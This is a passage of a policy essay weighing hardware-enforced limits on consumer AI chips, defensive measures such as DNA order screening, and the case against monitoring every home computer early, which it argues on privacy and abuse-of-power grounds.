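If governments slow algorithmic progress enough, they could use the extra time to design consumer chips that block a few dangerous uses without revealing anything else. Supporters suggest, for example, that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only software that an approved organisation has signed. Phones and game consoles already work similarly, and most owners don't mind.

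An approved program could still load a dangerous model, so the chip would have to check the model too. Someone would also have to decide which programs and models to sign. Today an owner who dislikes the limits on a console can buy a PC, but a law requiring such limits on all fast chips would take away that choice.

If engineers needed five years to develop a private and reliable check, three years to put it into new chips and ten for old cards to wear out, coverage would reach 99% in about 2045. That would be before home training became feasible if the compute it requires fell 1.5-fold a year, but too late if it fell 1.9-fold or faster. Research on such hardware is still worth funding because it commits nobody to using it. The monitoring systems for data centres that Alexander expects within one or two years would be a good place to start, since data centres have few owners and inspectors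 can visit them.

### Defences and policing

Governments could also accept that some machines will always be unmonitored and make misuse harder in other ways. They could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, pay for better detection of new diseases, and help hospitals and utilities fix vulnerable software. Police could concentrate on suspects and suppliers. These measures work whatever computer an attacker uses, including one that a state has hidden or a burglar has stolen.

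Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A new pathogen might spread in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Defenders look better placed in computer security. A software company can use a capable model to find its own flaws before attackers get the same model, though many customers install fixes slowly.

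Their objection is a strong reason not to rely on defence alone, particularly against pathogens, but it does little to justify spending the money on monitoring home computers instead, since that would come too late. Defence is also useful if the forecasts are wrong, because hospitals face ordinary epidemics and cyberattacks anyway. If a government expects dangerous models to reach gaming PCs between 2027 and 2029, few measures other than defence and controlling releases could make a difference by then.

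### The case against monitoring every machine early

Monitoring every phone, PC and graphics card before anyone knows it is necessary would immediately take some privacy, and some control over their own machines, from billions of people. They would benefit only if a catastrophe could begin on an ordinary computer, the monitoring could recognise the danger, and the person responsible didn't use an unmonitored machine. Even if each of these conditions independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 12.5%.

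Monitoring home computers may never be necessary. If large efficiency gains continue to appear only in large training runs, home computers may never train a dangerous model. If defences improve quickly enough, a model that looks dangerous today may do little harm by the time it fits on a gaming graphics card. A monitoring system built in 2027 would also be designed for that year's methods and might miss later ones.

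Inspecting a graphics card reveals more about its user than inspecting uranium does, although supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can account for the fuel in a nuclear power station without learning anything about the homes that use the electricity. But a graphics card does its general-purpose work in the owner's home, so an inspector can't check it without looking at that work.

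The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the system. An agency able to see and stop computation on every machine could use that power against journalists, political opponents or a religious minority. Good laws might prevent this at first, but a later government could change them and would inherit the equipment. Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt AI, yet they rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under a halt, the same as in a world with little regulation. Monitoring homes as well as data centres would presumably increase this risk.

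Irreversibility is therefore an argument both for and against universal monitoring, because a government may not be able to recover a released model, and citizens may not be able to recover their freedom from a government that watches every computer. Neither loss comes with a clear warning. Someone who thinks one home computer could soon be used to kill millions might still accept the political risk. But coverage would be late and incomplete, so starting universal monitoring early would bring most of the risk of abuse without preventing the attack that is supposed to justify it.

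Governments should first spend money and political effort on measures that help however fast algorithms improve and that a later government could undo. Registering and monitoring large groups of accelerators meets both conditions, as do testing models before release and strengthening defences. For home computers, governments could prepare without monitoring anyone by funding research on private hardware, collecting manufacturers' sales totals and paying for regular experiments on what small training runs can achieve. If those experiments showed that home training was becoming feasible, a legislature could consider stricter rules using evidence that is not available today.
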